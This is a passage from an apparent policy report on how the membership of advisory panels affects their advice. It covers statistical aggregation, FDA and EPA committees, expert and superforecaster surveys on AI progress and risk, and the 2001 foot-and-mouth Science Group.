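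All these numbers are invented, and the mixed panel's advantage comes mostly from the low correlation between the groups. If that correlation were also 0.6, the mixed panel would score 0.64 and gain nothing. Measured disagreements between forecasters, researchers and practitioners about AI suggest that the groups think differently, but no one can measure how their errors correlate without knowing the right answers.

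The formula also assumes that nobody leans high or low. Suppose instead that every member relies on the supplier's figures and guesses a week too low as a result. If b is the shared bias, each member's error is b plus her own variation, and the average squared error of the panel becomes:

b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding members doesn't reduce a bias they all share, because b² doesn't depend on the size of the panel. With a shared bias of one week, the ten researchers score 1.64 and the mixed panel 1.39, and a panel of a thousand would still be a week too low on average. Mixing helps only with a bias that some members lack. If the researchers guessed a week too low and the practitioners didn't, the mixed panel would be half a week too low, which would add only 0.25 to its score.

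### Condorcet's jury theorem

Many panels have to answer yes-or-no questions. The French mathematician Condorcet studied majority votes on such questions in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his result in modern form. It holds when all members have the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and members are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises with each larger odd number of members and approaches certainty.

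By Condorcet's jury theorem, if panel members judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 members is right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98%. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and enlarging the panel makes it worse.

The independence of members' votes is the assumption that real panels are most likely to violate. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other, but the votes still aren't independent, because the same evidence, concepts and methods have already influenced the members. If one member is wrong, others are more likely to be wrong too, because the error may come from something they all relied on.

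A modified theorem assumes independence only among members facing the same circumstances, such as the same evidence. This is more believable, but it requires members to be right more often than not in every set of circumstances, including those in which the evidence is misleading. The scientists who predicted that Cumbrian lambs would soon be safe were probably competent on most questions about radioactivity, but for this prediction they all relied on a model based on a different type of soil from Cumbria's.

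Suppose the shared evidence is sound on four questions out of five and misleading on the fifth. Each member is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading, which averages to 62%. That is above the 50% threshold in Condorcet's theorem, but a very large panel would be right on nearly all the questions with sound evidence and wrong on nearly all the others, so its success rate could never exceed 80%.

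The theorem supports asking several competent people with partly separate evidence, but it doesn't justify a minister in treating a conclusion as nearly certain because a 40-member panel agrees on it. It also doesn't apply to recommendations that depend on values, such as how much delay in treating patients to accept for a given reduction in risk, unless one of the answers is correct.

### Does diversity beat ability?

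A 2004 result seems to support mixed panels directly. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Lu Hong and Scott Page found that a randomly chosen team could outperform a team of the best individual performers. Their explanation was that the best performers in a large pool tend to resemble each other, so they all get stuck at the same point in a problem.

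The result concerns searching for solutions, which works differently from averaging. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the benefit to combinations of tools that achieve more together than separately. On the hospital panel, a computer scientist might propose blocking all outside messages to the agent. An engineer might explain that test results arrive that way and suggest a filter, and the computer scientist might then find a hole in the filter. Averaging their first ideas would not have produced the final one. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explained that Hong and Page meant diversity in how people represent and attack a problem, which doesn't necessarily follow from race, gender or age.

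Hong and Page supported the claim with a theorem and a computer simulation. The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed that the theorem was false as stated and argued that it became trivial once corrected. It assumes that any one problem solver sometimes fails, that the whole pool working together always succeeds, and that many copies of one solver do no better than a single copy. Fifty solvers drawn at random from a pool of six, with repeats allowed, will almost certainly include all six, so they will succeed. The best fifty of 10,000 drawn the same way will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, so they will sometimes fail. Thompson argued that because the theorem depends on copies, it has no bearing on hiring people.

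No two solvers in the simulation were the same. Each searched for the highest of 2,000 values using a list of three step lengths between 1 and 20, which allowed 6,840 possible solvers. A team of ten solvers chosen at random did better than a team of the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but disputed the explanation. If diversity were the cause, teams chosen to be as diverse as possible should do better still, yet in her runs every such team did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the simulation showed the value of randomness, which computer scientists already knew.

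This is a strong objection to Hong and Page's evidence, though it rests on one measure of diversity, which counts how many step lengths two solvers have in different positions. It also doesn't refute the modest point that a second person with a different approach can sometimes improve on the first person's answer. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication, similarly concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't provide reliable evidence of when. Hong and Page's work therefore gives a ministry reason to wonder whether the ten most eminent applicants all think alike, but it doesn't show that the ministry would do better to appoint less able people because they think differently.

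### Votes on American drug committees

The best data on whether membership changes advice come from committees that advise the FDA on drugs. Their members vote, so researchers can compare votes with financial ties. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 1,379 members who cast 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She estimated how the odds of voting for the company whose drug was under review varied with a member's financial ties.

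Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties (p = 0.03). Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds (p = 0.005). Those with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.48). If members without ties supported the sponsor 60% of the time, members with ties only to the sponsor would support it about 69% of the time, and those on an advisory board for the sponsor alone about 88% of the time.

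These estimates are less precise than they look. A rough calculation from the p-values suggests that the true ratio for advisory board members could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 15. For members with ties to several companies, the range is about 0.8 to 1.75. That range includes 1.49, the estimate for members with an exclusive tie, so the study doesn't clearly show that ties to competitors cancel a bias towards the sponsor. It does give fairly good evidence that members with an exclusive tie vote differently from those with none.

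The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) found that a median of about 13% of people had a reported conflict. On a committee of twelve, that is one or two people. A conflict that made one of them somewhat more likely to vote yes would rarely change the majority, and so would rarely change the committee's conclusion.

Other research has found smaller effects or none. A 2006 study found a "small" relationship between some kinds of conflict of interest and votes, according to a co-author's testimony at an FDA hearing, published by the consumer group CSPI (2024). *FDA Advisory Committees* (Golec and Cooper, 2015) examined over 5,700 votes on 416 drug evaluations and found almost no evidence that conflicts affected them. If anything, conflicts were associated with fewer recommendations for approval. Members with conflicts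 were also about 40% less likely to have opposed a drug that the FDA later approved, which Golec and Cooper took as a sign that these members might be better judges.

That last inference is weak because the FDA hears the committee's advice before it decides, so its decision isn't an independent test of that advice. Golec and Cooper also compared recommendations with stock market predictions, but a share price reflects what investors expect the committee and the FDA to do as well as how good the drug is. Their institute's board included lawyers from Pfizer and other large companies, which is a reason to read the work carefully, though the finding of no effect agrees with some earlier studies.

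*Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict* examines votes by a Japanese committee writing guidelines on gout. Eight members had financial conflicts of interest and 18 did not, and both groups voted on the same questions. On one question, all eight members with conflicts opposed drug treatment at least conditionally, as did 16 of the other 18. Three of the eight opposed it outright, compared with two of the 18. The numbers are tiny, but they don't suggest that conflicts made members more favorable to drug treatment.

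All this research tests whether the balance of financial interests on a committee matters. It doesn't test whether a committee with more practising doctors would give different advice from one with more researchers. Even labels that seem to describe a member's interests can mislead. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that some of the patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees belong to groups that drug companies help to fund.

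### One soot limit, several committees

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has more than once replaced most of the people who advise it on air pollution, which comes closer to testing the effect of changing a whole panel. Its Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee reviews the limits on soot, the fine particles that lodge deep in the lungs. In October 2018 the agency dismissed a larger panel of specialists that had been helping the committee with its review.

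The committee's chair, an industry consultant named Tony Cox, proposed restricting which studies the agency could treat as valid instead of weighing all the available evidence, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. This dispute was about which evidence to admit, and it began well before anyone had to propose a limit. Frey (2019) objected in comments to the committee that Cox's definitions of causation were unhelpful and would "obfuscate" the issue. Seventeen of the dismissed specialists also commented jointly on the committee's draft in the Environmental Protection Network's *Written Comments from 17 Members of the CASAC PM Review Panel* (2019).

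The committee split over the annual limit, and EPA kept it at 12 micrograms per cubic metre in its *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2020). The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Panel* reported that the dismissed specialists had kept meeting without the agency and concluded that the limit needed tightening.

After a change of president, the EPA dismissed Cox in 2021 and made new appointments to all seven seats on the committee. In 2022 the new committee agreed in a draft letter, quoted by JD Supra, that the limit was "not sufficiently protective of public health and should be lowered". The agency cut the limit to 9 micrograms in 2024, and a federal appeals court upheld the cut in June 2026, according to The Allegheny Front's *What a court ruling on upholding a Biden-era air quality standard means* (2026). By then another administration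 had replaced the committee again and brought Cox back as chair, according to Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*.

The advice changed along with the members, but the later committee could also read newer studies, and the EPA cited new research when it lowered the limit. The best evidence that membership mattered is that the dismissed specialists reached a firmer conclusion than Cox's committee at about the same time. But earlier officials had chosen those specialists, so they weren't a random sample of scientists either.

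It also isn't obvious which committee was biased. Cox told E&E News, in *EPA science board 'reset' renews tensions over bias*, that an EPA ethics review had found no conflict in his past consulting. In the same article, a former member of the agency's broader Science Advisory Board questioned that board's reliance on academics. University researchers held 36 of its seats in January 2017, but only 22 by March 2018. However, GAO, Congress's auditor, found a notable change in membership or turnover at only four of 18 EPA committees after January 2017.

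Membership can also affect whether anyone uses the advice. The EPA commissioned a scientific assessment of airborne lead but didn't rely on the resulting 1972 report because of concern about panel members and contributors with ties to the oil and lead industries, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. The lead industry used the report in its publicity. Drummond, Gray and colleagues found in an experiment, described in *Public perceptions of federal science advisory boards depend on their composition*, that members of the public thought boards with a majority of industry scientists were more likely to promote business interests.

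### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Governments choose advisers partly for what they expect them to say. If an administration that wants looser limits appoints sceptics who then recommend looser limits, their advice may have changed the decision or only justified one the administration had already made. The EPA's critics and defenders have accused each other of choosing advisers for their expected views.

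Drug companies look for the same experts as the FDA, so members of its drug committees who have ties to industry may also have more expertise. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) therefore described an attempt to estimate skill and bias separately, using members' degrees, specialities and publications. A doctor may also join a company's advisory board because she already thinks its drug works. She would then have voted for the drug without the tie, and comparing members with and without ties would wrongly attribute her vote to the money.

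The FDA reviews members' interests before each advisory committee meeting, and GAO's *FDA Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest* describes how reviews for the FDA's opioid committees led to recusals and a waiver. If this screening removes the people with the most serious conflicts, a study of the remaining votes will probably underestimate how much those conflicts matter.

A much better test would be to assign qualified people at random to two panels with different mixes of professional backgrounds, then give both panels the same question and evidence. Since the answers could differ by luck, measuring the effect would take many pairs of panels. Governments would probably find this expensive, and a minister might not want two official answers to the same question. A cheaper option would be to ask every member for a private answer at the first meeting, which would at least show whether people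 with different professional backgrounds started with different views.

### Keeping the members and changing the method

A government that can't or won't change a panel's membership can still change how the panel works, for example by using structured elicitation. A facilitator privately asks each member for an estimate, a range and their reasons, then circulates the answers without names. Members discuss the answers and revise their estimates, which the facilitator combines using a rule everyone knew beforehand.

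Asking members for private estimates can stop them from simply following the chair. If open discussion led the ten researchers to copy each other and raised their correlation from 0.6 to 0.8, the variance of their average would rise from 0.64 to 0.82. Private estimates could prevent that increase, but they couldn't lower the variance to the mixed panel's 0.39, because the researchers would still share training and evidence. Preventing discussion altogether would also stop members from telling each other useful facts.

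Another method is to give more weight to members with a better track record. The facilitator asks everyone a set of questions with known answers, or scores their past forecasts, and calculates the weights from the results. Suppose the practitioners' typical error is two weeks and the researchers' is one. With equal weights, the evenly mixed panel has a variance of 0.95, higher than that of a panel of ten researchers. If the researchers' average counts for 84% and the practitioners' for 16%, the variance falls to 0.60, slightly lower than with ten researchers. Dropping the practitioners would leave five researchers and a variance of 0.68, so less accurate advisers can still improve a panel's estimate if they make different mistakes.

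But the weights have to be roughly right. If the facilitator gave the practitioners 84% of the weight by mistake, the variance would be about 2. Setting good weights requires many scored answers to similar questions, and there may be few for frontier AI. A member who predicted last year's hospital software well might predict an agent with new abilities poorly.

Recording dissent doesn't change a panel's average view, but it shows ministers the disagreement behind it. British committees are supposed to record dissent in writing, and FDA committees do it by voting. CSPI argued in 2024 that the FDA should keep these votes, which made Pham-Kanter's study possible. But recorded dissent can give a weak objection more prominence than it deserves. A 1996 Canadian committee on cigarettes had three tobacco company scientists among its ten members. Its report printed pro-industry minority opinions,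 some of them disputing widely accepted facts, directly below the majority's conclusions.

A panel can only record doubts that its members have, so if no member knows that the AI agent shares a login with the laboratory, the panel's report will not include a minority opinion questioning the blood results.

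## Where forecasters, researchers and practitioners disagree about AI

Mixing professions on a panel improves its estimates only if the professions tend to make different mistakes. Since 2022 researchers have repeatedly asked forecasters, academics and company scientists the same questions about AI, and some of the correct answers are now known. They have studied deployment practitioners much less.

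### Whom the surveys count as experts

The most detailed comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Since June 2025 it has sent new questions about once a month to the same group of people, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they wanted the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. The panel is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the pool from which governments pick advisers.

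The first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The computer scientists mostly qualified through heavily cited work or highly rated conference papers. The company employees qualified by contributing to a frontier model or working for an AI firm that had raised a lot of money. The policy researchers came from institutes such as RAND and Brookings.

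Most of the panel's 60 superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The others qualified by doing very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Both contests were about geopolitics, so a superforecaster may know little about AI. However, those on this panel spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the experts.

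Employees of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who replied. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI catastrophe, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who replied. When Murphy and colleagues gave the underrepresented groups more weight, their main results barely changed. This reweighting helps only if the company employees who replied think like the ones who didn't.

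The industry group also closely resembles the academic one. Its members had a median of 9,100 academic citations where data existed, compared with 7,100 for the computer scientists. Most of them publish research, and the selection rules gave Murphy and colleagues no particular reason to invite, for example, an engineer who runs a hospital's AI agent.

### Forecasts in 2026

The table gives median forecasts from two Forecasting Research Institute surveys, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (April and May 2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (May and June 2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

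| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
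| Chance by 2030 that America, Britain or the EU restricts an AI system's first release on safety grounds | 50% | 50% | – |

Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers on every row of the table. Where the table also includes the public's answer, it is far from both, except on the short-term software question. Superforecasters were more worried than experts about a major harmful event, but they were also more likely to expect AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive over the next 20 years (70%, against 58% of experts). These views are compatible, since a technology can do a lot of good and still cause a disaster.

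The AGI dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Allowing for the other 20%, the typical expert probably thinks AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. The survey counts AGI as having arrived when most of the panel agrees that it has, so each forecast is partly a guess about other panelists' opinions.

In an earlier, similar question, Murphy and colleagues asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. They first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability that the average expert gave to rapid progress. But an expert could answer 23% because she expected that share of the panel to choose "rapid", while being almost sure that they would be wrong. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers spotted the problem and the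 institute revised its report. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing among the standard weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring (the influence of the first number a respondent sees).

### Early results

Some of these forecasts already look slow. The software questions use a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which rates a task by how long it takes a skilled human. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, most of the way to the level that experts and superforecasters expected for December. The median expert did not expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030, which is fewer than one and a half doublings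 from the Mythos result.

In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was still too low, but the small number of problems exaggerates the error.

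The precise wording needed to score a forecast can also exclude events that governments care about. The question about restricting a release is an example. On 12 June, two days after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as the predicted event because Anthropic had already released both models. A minister who had asked the panel how soon governments would step in would probably have wanted it to count.

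### Universities and companies

Murphy and colleagues found that differences in views on AI between computer scientists, economists, company employees and policy researchers were small and rarely statistically significant. Across 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, 32 were significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. This gives little support to the common view that company employees are enthusiastic about AI and economists are sceptical.

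The experts disagreed with one another even though there was no difference between the groups. When asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, a quarter said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more. Their employers explained little of the spread, so a government could appoint two professors who disagree sharply, or a professor and a company scientist who agree on nearly everything.

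Heads of frontier AI companies are the exception. They had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much sooner than most of the panel expected. Their predictions may reflect inside knowledge or a financial stake, but in either case an advisory panel that hears from the industry only through its chief executives would get a forecast of unusually fast progress.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of the American economy, also found that different groups made similar forecasts. It surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected economic growth of 2.5% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title gives the average chance of at least "moderate" AI progress by 2030 as 61% among economists,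 62% among the industry and policy experts, 55% among superforecasters and 59% among the public.

Karger and colleagues also separated the experts' disagreement about how fast AI will improve from their disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy. Each respondent gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress, then forecast the economy in each case. Most of the disagreement about long-run economic outcomes was about AI's effects rather than its rate of progress. Even when told to assume rapid progress, economists gave an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050.

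The economists who expected modest effects wrote that businesses take time to absorb new tools and that electrification took decades to raise productivity. Both claims are about deployment. If the main dispute is about how capable systems become useful, an engineer who has spent a year getting one hospital's agent through its security checks may add more than another opinion about the speed of AI progress.

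Groups with similar forecasts can also give governments different advice. In one comparison, 14% of economists supported a government job guarantee in response to AI, compared with 57% of the public, though both groups expected the same growth.

### The tournament of 2022

Specialists and superforecasters disagreed much more about the risk of catastrophe. From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. A catastrophe meant the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. Specialists put the chance of human extinction from any cause at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%.

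The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that rewarded arguments that improved other people's forecasts, but months of discussion changed few minds. The institute later brought together people chosen for their opposing views on AI. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. By their own estimates, learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would close the 20-point gap by only about one point.

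This suggests that the dispute rests more on assumptions about how the world works than on facts that will soon be available, so a panel may not reach agreement through discussion. A panel with only one of the two groups would have given a government a catastrophe estimate that differed from the other group's by a factor of about six, and its members would have had little reason to notice.

But the gap may have little to do with forecasting skill or technical knowledge. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on existential risk, compared with 11%. People who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. Studying those dangers may also have made the specialists afraid, and the tournament can't separate the two effects.

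So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 short-term questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group assigned to the outcomes that occurred on four AI measures.

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
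| AI's score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Specialists did better than the other group, but neither did well. The specialists gave a 24.6% probability to something that happened, which earns a Brier score of 0.57, while the other group gave it 9.7%, which earns 0.82. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Both groups' forecasts were too low, so averaging them would have produced a worse forecast than the specialists' own.

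The specialists' advantage on AI might reflect real insight, but the climate questions give some reason for doubt. Climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The real figure was $7.50. The specialists also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than the superforecasters did. Specialists in both fields expected faster technical progress than superforecasters, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. The two groups of specialists were different people, so the shared optimism may be a coincidence, or people who work on a technology may tend to expect faster progress.

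The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there is no evidence that the median beat the rule either. An advisory panel could reasonably start from the current trend and ask members to justify moving away from it.

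Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with how worried they were about the long term, so these results don't help a minister decide whose estimate of the risk of catastrophe to believe.

### Moving closer since 2022

The groups have moved closer together, at least on AI's importance, and events seem to have contributed more to this than argument. In 2025 and again in 2026, LEAP's members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them in nine months.

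Superforecasters may now expect slightly faster progress in AI capabilities than the experts do. In 2022 they gave AI progress less than half the probability that specialists did. In LEAP's first three surveys, in 2025, they forecast less progress than the experts on 26% of questions and more on 4%, with no clear difference on the rest. By spring 2026 their median dates for AGI and for eight-hour software tasks were slightly earlier than the experts'. This reversal may not last, because the questions and the people changed between surveys, and a three-year difference in a forecast for mid-century means little.

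Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, objected to how a post by the institute in February 2026 described their views on when AI would match them at forecasting. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* rejected the word "bullish" and argued that the full report was more nuanced than the post. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the value of human forecasters, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

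Expert views on catastrophe are harder to track over time. In the 2026 survey of major risks, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress was rapid by 2030 and 2% if it was slow. These figures are conditional, so they can't be compared directly with the 12% from 2022. They show that an adviser's estimate of the risk depends heavily on how fast she expects AI to improve, so a panel trying to understand its own disagreement should ask about expected progress and catastrophic risk separately.

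### A trial with software developers

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial that compared people who use AI at work with outside specialists. Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

Economists predicted that AI would cut the time developers took per task by 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. The developers themselves predicted 24%. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

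The developers' forecasts were closer than the outsiders', so knowing the work helped a little. But the developers didn't notice the slowdown while it was happening, which suggests that a practitioner's impression shouldn't be treated as a measurement. They also weren't the most confident group, although the certainty trough predicts that users of a technology will be. Adding them to a panel of economists would have improved its average forecast, but the forecast would still have been wrong about the direction of the effect because everyone expected AI to save time.

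The slowdown METR reported in 2025 was out of date within a year, so it is a poor guide for governments assessing current tools. In a follow-up that began in late 2025, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result clearly ruled out zero effect. METR considered the new figures unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld the tasks where they would have missed it most. The true time saving was therefore probably larger.

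### Who is missing

The developers in METR's study used AI to write software, which is different from running an AI system that other people depend on. None of these surveys reports deployment practitioners' answers separately, though LEAP's company employees may include some. The finding that academics and industry largely agree is therefore mostly about two kinds of researcher.

This matters most for the risks that the panel considers most likely. Experts and superforecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as possible sources of a major AI-driven disaster. Security incident responders and the people who run power networks and hospital systems see early versions of both. They know how many manual backups exist and how many have stopped working, so they might think the panel's 62% estimate is too high or too low.

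LEAP also asked for forecasts of the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected reported losses in 2031 to be $70 billion if AI progresses rapidly and $46 billion if it progresses slowly. Responders could help judge how much of such a rise was due only to better reporting.

Surveying deployment practitioners would be inexpensive. LEAP pays its experts $2,000 a year, so a group of 76 practitioners, the same size as its industry group, would cost about $152,000 a year in fees. Finding them would be harder because they have no equivalent of a citation count or a forecasting record. The institute would have to ask hospitals, utilities and security firms whom they call when a system fails.

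## Foot-and-mouth disease in 2001: modellers and veterinarians

In March 2001 the British government had days to choose advisers on an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease. Sir David King, its chief scientific adviser, gathered an emergency advisory group in which modellers dominated the discussion. Their modelling supported killing the livestock on every farm next to an infected one. The group's two specialists on the virus objected strongly to this policy, and vets and modellers were still arguing about it ten years later.

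### Five weeks without a science group

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely kills adult cattle, pigs or sheep, but it weakens them, can kill many young animals and spreads very fast. Countries free of it can export meat and livestock more easily, so Britain usually responded by "stamping out" the disease, which meant killing infected herds and animals known to have been in contact with them.

According to the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry's *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (2002), pigs on a farm in Northumberland probably caught the virus around 7 February from waste food containing illegally imported meat. It spread to nearby sheep and then through Longtown market in Cumbria, which handled about 25,000 sheep in ten days. Infected sheep often show few signs, and nobody noticed. By the time a laboratory confirmed the first case on 20 February, the virus had reached at least 57 farms. The National Audit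 Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002) pointed out that the agriculture ministry's plans assumed no more than ten farms would be infected at once. The government banned livestock movements on 23 February.

On 11 March the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, said on television that he was "absolutely certain" the disease was under control. Vets had confirmed 164 cases by then, and more than 40,000 carcasses lay rotting in Cumbria. The next day the ministry's own scientists, using computer models, tentatively put the eventual total at 1,000 to 2,000 cases. The final figure was 2,026 infected farms. The forecast's apparent accuracy may have been partly luck, because the final figure also reflects measures the government adopted later.

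### The meeting of 21 March

Outside modellers became involved indirectly, through the Food Standards Agency, which was paying meat inspectors while abattoirs stood idle. Its head, Sir John Krebs, a zoologist who specialised in birds, wanted to know how long this would last. *Right man at right time* (Davis, 2001) reports that he invited experts from five universities and the Institute for Animal Health, the parent body of the Pirbright laboratory, to a meeting on 6 March. They told him that the time from diagnosis to slaughter was the key, but that they couldn't predict anything without data. The ministry agreed to share its data, and the teams had ten days to work with it.

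The modellers reported back on 21 March. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London said that under existing policy there could be up to 1,000 new cases a day by early May. He said officials could contain the epidemic if they killed infected animals within 24 hours and animals on neighbouring farms within 48. Mark Woolhouse, a veterinary epidemiologist at Edinburgh, used a different approach and found that cases were doubling every nine days.

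The two results are consistent. Vets confirmed about 29 cases a day between 11 and 22 March, and doubling that figure every nine days gives roughly 860 a day by 5 May. But both teams used the ministry's data, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it would have been if they had used separate observations.

King was at the meeting and went straight to the prime minister. King announced the 24-hour and 48-hour policy on 23 March and took over Krebs's experts, who became the Foot and Mouth Disease Science Group. The group first met on 26 March, 35 days into the epidemic.

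### Who sat on the Science Group

The fullest description of the early meetings comes from Alex Donaldson, a participant who disliked what he saw. He ran the Pirbright laboratory, which specialises in foot-and-mouth disease, and had examined the first infected pigs. In *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks*, Donaldson (2016) recalls 31 meetings between March and November, held daily for the first three weeks. Four teams of modellers dominated them. He and his colleague Paul Kitching were the two foot-and-mouth experts from Pirbright, and he writes that for long periods they were "spectators" to discussions between the modellers. He also quotes David Shannon, the agriculture ministry's chief scientist: "A formally constituted scientific advisory committee would have looked very different."

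Donaldson wrote this 15 years later, about an argument he had lost. He is also the source for Shannon's remark, and King had just taken over the scientific advice of Shannon's ministry. The Organic Research Centre (2020) gives some support, saying in a submission that its representatives heard Pirbright's deputy director complain to King that the modellers and King's committee were ignoring the laboratory's information on how the virus spread. But the centre thought the government was badly advised, so it wasn't neutral either.

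The government described the group's membership more broadly. In a parliamentary answer in Hansard (2002), the trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, listed government scientists, academics, practising vets and officials among the members. She added that the practising vets joined after the group began, to keep it in closer touch with what was happening on farms. These vets were the nearest equivalent to deployment practitioners, since they inspected farms and dealt with the slaughter.

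### How the models worked

*Models of foot-and-mouth disease* (Keeling, 2005) says that three very different models informed the response. Matt Keeling worked on one of them, and the University of Warwick's *Impact* calls this probably the first use of real-time modelling to guide policy. The Imperial model was behind the adjoining-farm cull.

The analysis treated the farm, rather than the animal, as the unit of infection. The modellers first used reported cases to estimate how many other farms each infected farm went on to infect. They then allowed for distance, because the ban on movements had changed which farms were in contact. Finally, they projected the epidemic under different slaughter rules and compared the results. The published version, *The foot-and-mouth epidemic in Great Britain* (2001), covered the first two months of spread.

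A hypothetical example shows why such a model favours killing the animals on neighbouring farms. Suppose an infected farm infects one other farm every four days, starting three days before the farmer notices the disease. If officials then take three days to kill the herd, the virus has six days to spread and reaches 1.5 farms on average, so the epidemic grows. If they kill the herd within 24 hours, the virus has four days and reaches one farm, so the epidemic stays level. If a third of the newly infected farms are next door and officials also clear those before they infect others, each infected farm produces only 0.67 farms that can pass the virus on, and the epidemic shrinks.

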